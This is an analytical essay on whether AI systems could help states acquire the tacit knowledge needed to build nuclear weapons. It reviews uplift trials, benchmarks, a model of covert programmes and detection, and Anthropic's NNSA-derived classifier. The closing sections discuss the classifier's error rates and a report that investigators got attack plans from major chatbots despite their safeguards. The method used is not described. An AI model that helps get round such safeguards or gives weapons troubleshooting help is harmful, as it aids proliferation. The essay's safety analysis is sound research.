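| Rules GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 85 | 0.48 points |
| Rules GPT-4o wrote after seeing conversations | 91 | None (0.09 points ahead) |

Beginners who used the rules GPT-4o drew from conversations came 0.52 points closer to the experts than those who used the experts' own rules, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. The advantage came from the examples of expert behaviour, since GPT-4o's rules were no better than those from the interviews when it had only its general knowledge. The advantage also disappeared when the team limited the model's rules to three steps, like the experts' guide, perhaps because a short list left out useful detail.

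The title overstates these results. Nearly all the improvement was in how caring the replies sounded, and usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of guide. GPT-4o's rules required beginners to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one option among many. GPT-4o then gave higher marks for caring to beginners who had followed its advice. Cho and colleagues repeated the analysis with other models and had experienced tutors rate a sample of replies, which makes the scores more believable. But nobody measured whether children learned more, and expert teachers may well know more about helping children learn than about sounding kind.

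Even so, a model may find patterns in experts' decisions that none of them has noticed, whereas an interviewer can collect only what they manage to say. This requires many recorded examples of experts and novices facing the same problem. Tutoring by text provides them easily, since the whole skill appears in the words on the screen. In a laboratory or factory, much of what experts do leaves no record, so anyone using this method there would have to start recording while the experts were still at work.

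### Newer models and longer projects

The models in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial in which beginners used models released in 2026, so there is no direct evidence of how much difference newer models would make.

Tests of the models alone, without people, give some indication of how far their help might carry a beginner. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many standard biology questions are no longer informative about what new models can do. Recent gains are mostly on the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. Planning a whole experiment remains hard for the models. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of tests in planning DNA work, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable laboratory plan 27 per cent of the time.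 Given ten attempts at each problem, it solved 36 of 50 at least once.

The failures in *BenchBench-Cloning* were rarely due to missing basic knowledge. Most plans were nearly right but contained a mistake that an experienced molecular biologist would have caught in a routine check. The ability to catch such mistakes resembles what weapons designers call judgement, although it may be fairly easy to train models to make routine checks. Until they do, a beginner who receives ten plans, of which one or two are sound, lacks the experience to tell which to use. An expert could read all ten and pick a sound one, which is one reason AI might help trained people more than beginners.

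The most recent trial with people tested programming instead. It is reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours to make a computer program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. The Fable users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Models released in 2026 therefore differ noticeably in how much they help people with computing. But the trial had no group without AI, and people can rerun a program within minutes to see whether a change has worked, which is seldom possible with a physical product.

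The laboratory trials did not include the trained engineers and scientists who would make up most of the staff of a large engineering project. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial wrote in reflections published by METR that studies of expert teams are possible but much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new. The researcher also warns that a trial may understate what people could do with AI, since many participants were slow to learn how to use it and better tools often appear months after a model is released.

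Time is a further difficulty. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. A trial that followed a team for the five years that Britain or France needed to build a bomb would begin with models that nobody used by the end. Its organisers could let the team switch to each new model, as Active Site did, but they would then be measuring the combined effect of several years of AI progress and could not tell which model had made the difference.

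## Whether superhumanly clear written answers could replace the skill

Beginners in the laboratory trials worked with AI models that were sometimes wrong and often wordy, and later systems may have neither fault. This section considers a hypothetical AI system that explains things more clearly than any human teacher, has read everything in print and will answer the same question a hundred times. It is what is sometimes called an oracle, a system that only answers questions and does not act in the world. How much of the skill of building a nuclear weapon would people with such a system still have to learn for themselves?

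Nobody has tested whether superhumanly clear written answers could replace the skill, so any answer has to start from why people have not written the knowledge down. Collins's categories cover most of the reasons: nobody happened to say it, it lies in bodily skill, or it belongs to a community. Other facts are missing from the documents because nobody has measured them. These are not tacit knowledge, but they are easy to mistake for it in the history of a weapons programme, because people with good documents get stuck in both cases.

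### Manuals, conversations and cameras

The value of written help depends partly on how much the writer knows about the reader's situation. A beginner whose bread will not rise has to guess which of a cookbook's twenty warnings applies, because the cookbook gives every reader the same page. A baker on the telephone can soon rule out most of the causes by asking how warm the kitchen is and how the dough feels. A baker standing in the kitchen may see at once that the beginner has bought the wrong flour, which the beginner would not have thought to mention.

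Almost all the historical evidence about written help concerns fixed documents, such as Fuchs's papers, the British manual and Khan's centrifuge plans. It therefore shows little about how much a patient conversation could have helped the same engineers. A chatbot is closer to such a conversation, since it can ask what went wrong and suggest what to check next.

A system connected to cameras and measuring instruments would be closer to the baker in the kitchen. With robots, it could do some of the work itself, but then it would no longer just be answering questions. The skill would have moved into a machine, as it did with PCR, and somebody would still have to build and repair the machine.

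### What nobody thought to say

A better explainer can help most with relational tacit knowledge, which by definition can be put into words. Human experts leave things out because they forget that others don't know them or run out of space. An AI system can write at any length and start from what the reader already understands. It could give the reasons for a specification as well as the specification itself, which Khan's stolen plans did not. It could also update its explanations every day, which may be all that was missing from Hudgins's unfinished textbook for weapons designers. Collins thought that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, so relational knowledge may be a large part of the problem.

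However, the system could explain only what it had been told or could work out from available evidence. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment reconstructed a bomb design from public sources, and a very capable system could presumably do at least as well, because the design follows from published physics. But published physics would have given little hint of the workshop habit that destroyed Iran's centrifuges, which was an accident of local practice.

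An answer can also explain too much. An endless number of details might matter in a workshop, and nobody could use an account that listed them all. Part of an expert's skill is knowing what to leave out. A conversation can avoid the problem by starting from the fault and working backwards, but only if the user describes the fault properly, which beginners often can't do. A camera may help, but it isn't enough by itself. The version of ChatGPT used at Los Alamos could watch video, and it still told volunteers to press a red button that wasn't there.

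It therefore seems that a good conversational system could supply most relational knowledge if it had learned from people who knew the work or from detailed records of what they did. A system with only public sources would supply much less.

### Skill in the hands

Polanyi's point about the bicycle holds however good the prose is. Clear answers are more likely to shorten the practice than to replace it. Learners waste a lot of time repeating mistakes that nobody has pointed out. A good coach sets exercises in a sensible order, says after each one what to change and tells the learner where to look.

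Somatic skill may also be less of a barrier than it sounds. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the beginners without AI managed to learn cell culture. Every industrial country employs machinists and technicians, so a government can hire people who already have many of the manual skills it needs. The judgement that weapons designers rely on also has little to do with manual skill.

However, heavier users of AI in that trial did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. A coach who works through text depends on the learner's account, which leaves out whatever the learner did not notice. Cameras can show a wrong movement, but not how hard someone is pressing. Even with perfect feedback, the learner has to repeat the task many times, which is slower and more expensive when the material is scarce and dangerous. Nobody has measured how much AI coaching can shorten this kind of training.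 It could plausibly save a good deal of time, but it is hard to see how it could replace the training entirely.

### Skill that belongs to a group

Speaking a language is a standard example of collective tacit knowledge, yet language models have learned to write fluent English mostly from text, without growing up among people who speak it. However much they understand, they have picked up many of a community's unwritten rules from what its members wrote. This is probably the best evidence that text can convey more than its writers can explain.

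A weapons laboratory also leaves written records, such as the many requests factories sent Livermore about scratched parts. A model trained on those requests and the designers' replies might learn which faults matter without anyone stating a rule, much as GPT-4o drew rules from expert tutors' replies to children.

But language models learned from the writing of many millions of people. A few dozen designers working in secret write far less, and they teach one another much of what they know in conversation or at the test site. People who use a model also don't necessarily learn the skills it has acquired, just as a traveller with a perfect interpreter can order dinner in any country without learning the language. This is a problem when somebody has to act without asking. For example, an answering system can't help an engineer in a weapons factory until the engineer has noticed a scratch and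 realised that a designer should hear about it.

Weapons programmes also need an organisation in which people admit mistakes and can stop a bad plan. Advice on how to run such an organisation has been in print for decades. The Iraqi scientists who knew they would miss Saddam Hussein's deadline were afraid to tell him, and clearer explanations would not have reduced their fear.

An answering system might help the ruler more than the scientists. President Perón announced Richter's fusion result without having it properly checked, and a leader who could privately ask a very capable system about such a claim might discover the mistake before announcing the result. He could also learn from it that a promised date was unrealistic. He would still have to accept the answer, though, and the rulers Hymans describes often had competent experts and ignored or jailed them.

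### Facts that nobody has measured

In 1943 the scientists at Los Alamos could not have learned from any book or teacher how plutonium from a reactor would behave, because nobody had measured it. An answering system could not have told them either, at least until it could calculate the answer from theory.

A powerful system might often be able to do that. It might also find the answer in measurements taken for another purpose, as staff did when they went back to Fogbank's development records. If neither worked, it could suggest which experiment would settle the most doubt. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* reports that some of them held a similar view, that AI could speed up research by identifying dead ends and helping to plan the work.

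Even a well-written prediction needs checking. Livermore's fusion laser took ten years longer to succeed than simulations had indicated. A better system might have needed fewer attempts, but it could not have shortened the preparation for each one. Fluent answers may also make people trust a prediction too much, as young designers trusted their codes too much during the 1958 moratorium.

A state that once had nuclear weapons would have many such measurements on file. Unlike a skill, a recorded measurement is not lost when the person who made it retires. But a new factory or supplier could still bring new unknowns, as Fogbank's makers found.

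### The case that AI compresses tacit knowledge

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025) give the fullest argument that AI will weaken the knowledge barrier. They argue that language models may soon substitute for the skilled people a government needs to design a bomb and hide the work. In the worst case, they think, the best systems could rival whole design teams within a few years, "especially in compressing tacit knowledge".

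Their reason is partly commercial. A company that wants to sell one model to every industry trains it on all of science, so the model also learns things relevant to weapons. The lack of a civilian market for such knowledge therefore does not hold AI back the way it would hold back a specialised program.

Montgomery expects governments to find new technologies as hard to absorb as the Khan network's customers found centrifuges. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operations. The comparison rather supports Montgomery. The racers were valuable because they had already practised flying drones, but using a chatbot every day doesn't give people practice at building nuclear weapons. The article cites two works for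 the compression of tacit knowledge. One of them, a philosophy paper by Budding, is about whether language models have tacit knowledge themselves, not whether they can pass it on to people.

The article's mathematical model is about whether a secret programme would escape notice. It gives would-be nuclear states a score, P, for their ability to avoid detection, and gives the rest of the world a score, D, for its ability to detect them. The difference between the two is the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

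RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P starts at 20 in 2025 and D at 50, so detection begins well ahead. D rises in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments tend to improve inspections after a crisis. P follows an S-shaped curve that rises quickly at first and levels off at 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g depends on how fast AI and related technologies improve. The chance of detection then depends on the gap, and never falls below 10 per cent:

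Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

Finally, the model assumes that states begin secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years on average. The expected number of undetected attempts is this rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years.

Allison and Herzog run the model with three speeds of progress and add two variations. In one, governments pay for three large improvements in detection within six years. In the other, states that had held back are tempted to try once hiding becomes easy, which can raise the rate of attempts to as much as four times normal. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

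| Speed of progress | Early doubling time | Basic case | Better detection | More states tempted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The erosion of tacit knowledge is an assumption of this model, not a finding. The seven-month doubling time comes from a rule of thumb about how quickly some AI capabilities improve, and the model applies it directly to a state's ability to hide a weapons programme. The article does not show that this ability improves with AI at anything like that rate.

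The results also depend heavily on when P overtakes D. The formula gives an 89 per cent chance of discovery when detection leads by five points, and 21 per cent when the hidden programme leads by five. P overtakes D after a little more than six years in the slowest scenario and after about one year in the fastest, which would be some time in 2026. There is no public sign that this has happened, though a successfully hidden programme would not leave one.

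The model's most important omission on the question of skill is failure through incompetence. An undetected effort as hopeless as Libya's would count the same as one that produced a bomb. The 76 per cent figure comes mainly from the assumption about temptation. At the normal rate of attempts, the chance of at least one going undetected would be only 36 per cent, even if each had the maximum 90 per cent chance of escaping detection for the whole decade. The numbers behind the temptation effect rest, by the article's own account, on "plausibility rather than precedent".

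The paper also appears to be wrong to claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. Its own formula implies a fall of about 6 per cent.

Allison and Herzog say they intend the index to organise thinking, not to predict, and it is useful for that. It makes clear that detection improves in steps while commercial technology improves continuously, and that early spending on detection is worth more than late spending. It also supports their conclusion that if the technology moves fast enough, better detection will not be enough, and governments will have to control access to AI models or give states less reason to want the bomb. But the index cannot settle whether AI passes on tacit knowledge.

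### More sceptical assessments

Organisations that work on nuclear security have generally been more cautious. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, reports on workshops held in 2025 with a Vienna disarmament research centre. It concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". The workshop experts thought it was much harder in the nuclear field than in biology to identify particular knowledge that is dangerous by itself.

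The Frontier Model Forum considered only theft and sabotage at civilian sites. Its experts left out weapons development because they could not make progress on it without classified information. The conclusion is hardly surprising when applied to a group trying to steal material, but it is weak evidence about a government that can produce its own. The forum's members also sell the models whose risks it assessed, although its emphasis on material agrees with a long tradition of independent work.

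Several of the people interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report worried that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to produce material in secret, and the report says that AI could make tacit knowledge more accessible. Interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a whole nuclear weapons enterprise. Shaw and colleagues present these views as a range of opinions, not a consensus, and they did not set out to study how far AI could help less capable groups. The report is evidence that serious people consider the transfer of tacit knowledge possible, but it does not show that any of them has seen it happen.

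The two positions are closer than they look. Someone can believe that AI will teach people most of what weapons engineers know and still think it will make little difference, because obtaining the fissile material takes longer than learning the skills.

### When know-how sets the pace

Suppose a government needs six years to produce fissile material and four years to learn to design and build the weapon. If it does both at once, the bomb takes six years. An AI teacher that halves the learning time doesn't shorten this, because the designers still have to wait for the material. If the learning can start only when the material is ready, the bomb takes ten years, and the same teacher cuts that to eight.

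Suppose that other countries have a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering the programme, so its chance of escaping notice for n years is 0.8ⁿ. A state that spent five years on material and then four on learning would have an 87 per cent chance of being discovered. With a teacher so good that the learning took no time, the programme would last only five years and the chance would fall to 67 per cent. The table adds some less extreme cases.

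| Situation | Time without AI | Time with AI | Chance of discovery without AI | Chance of discovery with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years of production, four of learning alongside; AI halves the learning | 6 years | 6 years | 74% | 74% |
| Six years of production, then four of learning; AI halves the learning | 10 years | 8 years | 89% | 83% |
| Five years of production, then four of learning; AI removes the learning | 9 years | 5 years | 87% | 67% |
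| Material already in hand, four years of learning; AI halves the learning | 4 years | 2 years | 59% | 36% |

Know-how matters most in the last row. That row covers a buyer who found material on a black market, or a state that disarmed but kept a store of enriched uranium, as South Africa did. Only the need to learn slows these programmes down, so anything that shortens the learning shortens the whole programme.

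Real programmes usually fall between the first two rows. The Soviet and British designers worked for years while others built the reactors, but teams can't learn everything about a material before they have any of it. A good teacher could save more time when more of the learning has to wait for the material.

The example also assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every year, which is probably wrong. Allison and Herzog point out that inspectors and intelligence agencies concentrate on the production of material, because the final work on a weapon is much harder to see. If the chance of discovery were 20 per cent in each of six years of production but only 5 per cent in each of four later years of learning, the overall chance would be 79 per cent. Halving the learning time would lower it to 76 per cent. An AI teacher would then give the government its bomb two years earlier, but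 would hardly improve its chance of keeping the secret.

All this assumes that the learning eventually succeeds. A state like Libya might never have managed it, and a good teacher could turn a programme that would have failed into one that succeeded slowly, a benefit the table doesn't capture. But answers alone would not have given Libya working institutions or reliable electricity.

### A teacher that does not retire

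The uninvention argument depends on skill being lost when the people who have it die, but an AI system that had learned from the last generation of designers could continue to teach it after their deaths.

A trained model would also blur the line between tacit and explicit knowledge, because it is a file and can be copied, unlike a skilled person. If a model had learned from thousands of decisions which scratched parts to reject, people might not be able to find the rule in its numbers or put it into words, but anyone with the file could copy it and ask it about the next part. The skill would still be tacit in the sense that nobody could state it, but it would no longer have to be passed from person to person to survive. For practical purposes, this part of the designers' skill would be as permanent as any widely copied document.

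Clear written answers could replace the skill only if somebody recorded enough of it first. Terrier, the search tool at Los Alamos, finds documents and isn't meant to imitate designers. One of the experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues imagined going much further, to a fully digital American weapons complex with "digital twins", detailed virtual copies of physical systems. Livermore has already built a workshop that mirrors some of the tools at a production plant in Kansas City, so that its staff understand how those tools behave. Such projects are meant to make the existing complex run better, but a full record of how the factories and the people in them work would also be the best thing to have after a long hiatus.

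A store like this has weaknesses too. Shaw and colleagues warn that a digital twin of the stockpile would be a target for attack and would need the strongest possible protection. A stolen copy would be much more useful than the incomplete plans that Khan brought home. They also mention deskilling, in which people lose familiarity with the routine tasks they hand to AI. A laboratory that relied on such a system might have fewer experienced designers by the time a government closed it, and a later generation would depend on answers that nobody alive could check.

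An AI system trained on the last practitioners could not preserve everything. Later teams would still need practice, working factories and an organisation whose members trusted one another, and they would face new unknowns wherever equipment or materials had changed. Nobody has tried to revive a lost craft this way, so how much time it would save is a guess. But even a general-purpose system that had never seen a classified document could probably shorten the trial and error of reinvention. A state returning to nuclear weapons after a two-generation hiatus would then need less time than it would have in 1995, whether or not anyone had tried to save the knowledge.

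Faster relearning would shorten the warning that MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped disarmament would provide. Inspectors would have fewer years to catch a government that was relearning how to build nuclear weapons. The victims of cheating could also rebuild sooner. That makes Schell's idea of deterring rivals with the ability to rebuild a little more believable, but it does the same for the idea's dangers in a crisis.

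Disarming governments could agree to destroy any AI model specialised in weapons design along with the warheads. This would be a sensible treaty term but very hard to verify, because a copy of the model fits on a disk and gives off no radiation. Disbanding a community of experts is easier in this respect, since retired designers cannot be copied.

### What an answering system should withhold

Refusing to repeat textbook facts about nuclear weapons would inconvenience students, historians and people following the news, and would hardly slow down a government that can find the same facts in a library. If the analysis above is right, those facts matter less than help working out why a particular attempt failed and what to change next, which documents have never provided. An answering system should therefore be strictest about troubleshooting and tailored advice for anyone who appears to be working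 on a weapon.

This kind of help is also the hardest to recognise. Engineers in ordinary factories ask every day why a part has cracked or a machine has started to vibrate. A single question of this kind may have nothing nuclear about it, and a system that refused them all would be useless to most of its customers. The Frontier Model Forum described a similar difficulty when it doubted that anyone could identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful in isolation. Harmful requests differ from ordinary ones mostly in their purpose, and the evidence of that purpose is spread over a whole conversation or several.

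The best-documented attempt to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy is American. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that an official described testing whether AI could produce nuclear or radiological risks as a national security imperative. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) probe its models in a secure setting for a year. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs meant to make that distinction, written at a level of secrecy that allowed a private company to use it.

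Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations roughly as a spam filter labels email. It tested the classifier on artificial conversations to avoid using customers' private ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning conversations and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right.

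These results are good, but the test was easy. Judging by the percentages, nearly three-quarters of the artificial conversations were concerning. If there were about 300 in all, roughly 80 were harmless, and a classifier that raised no false alarms on those 80 could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. In real use almost every conversation is harmless. If one in 100,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case.

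The classifier raised false alarms once it was running on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's own staff, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations when it announced the system. It has also, understandably, not published the NNSA's list, so outsiders cannot tell how the classifier treats a troubleshooting question.

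Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) called the line between legitimate research and harmful use tricky to draw. Legitimate users who are wrongly flagged for a second look lose little beyond some privacy, but a wrongful refusal can stop a student's coursework or an engineer's repair. In biology, Anthropic (2026) says the safeguards on its Claude Opus 5.5 model also restrict research abilities that people could use for good as well as harm. It accepted this because the model is better at the kind of work that new biological weapons would require. The weapons thresholds in its October 2026 model reports are for chemical and biological weapons, so the nuclear classifier appears to be an extra precaution outside that system.

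The cooperation with the government has also proved fragile. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. A private company can't keep such a classifier up to date by itself, because it doesn't know which details the government considers sensitive.

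Safeguards also fail in practice. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that in November 2026 federal investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the protections on all four. A classifier on a company's servers does nothing about models that anyone can download and run privately. Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover such models, since somebody could retrain them for weapons work. A government with its own computers and records of past weapons work could also train a private system, and no company's rules about what to withhold would apply to it.
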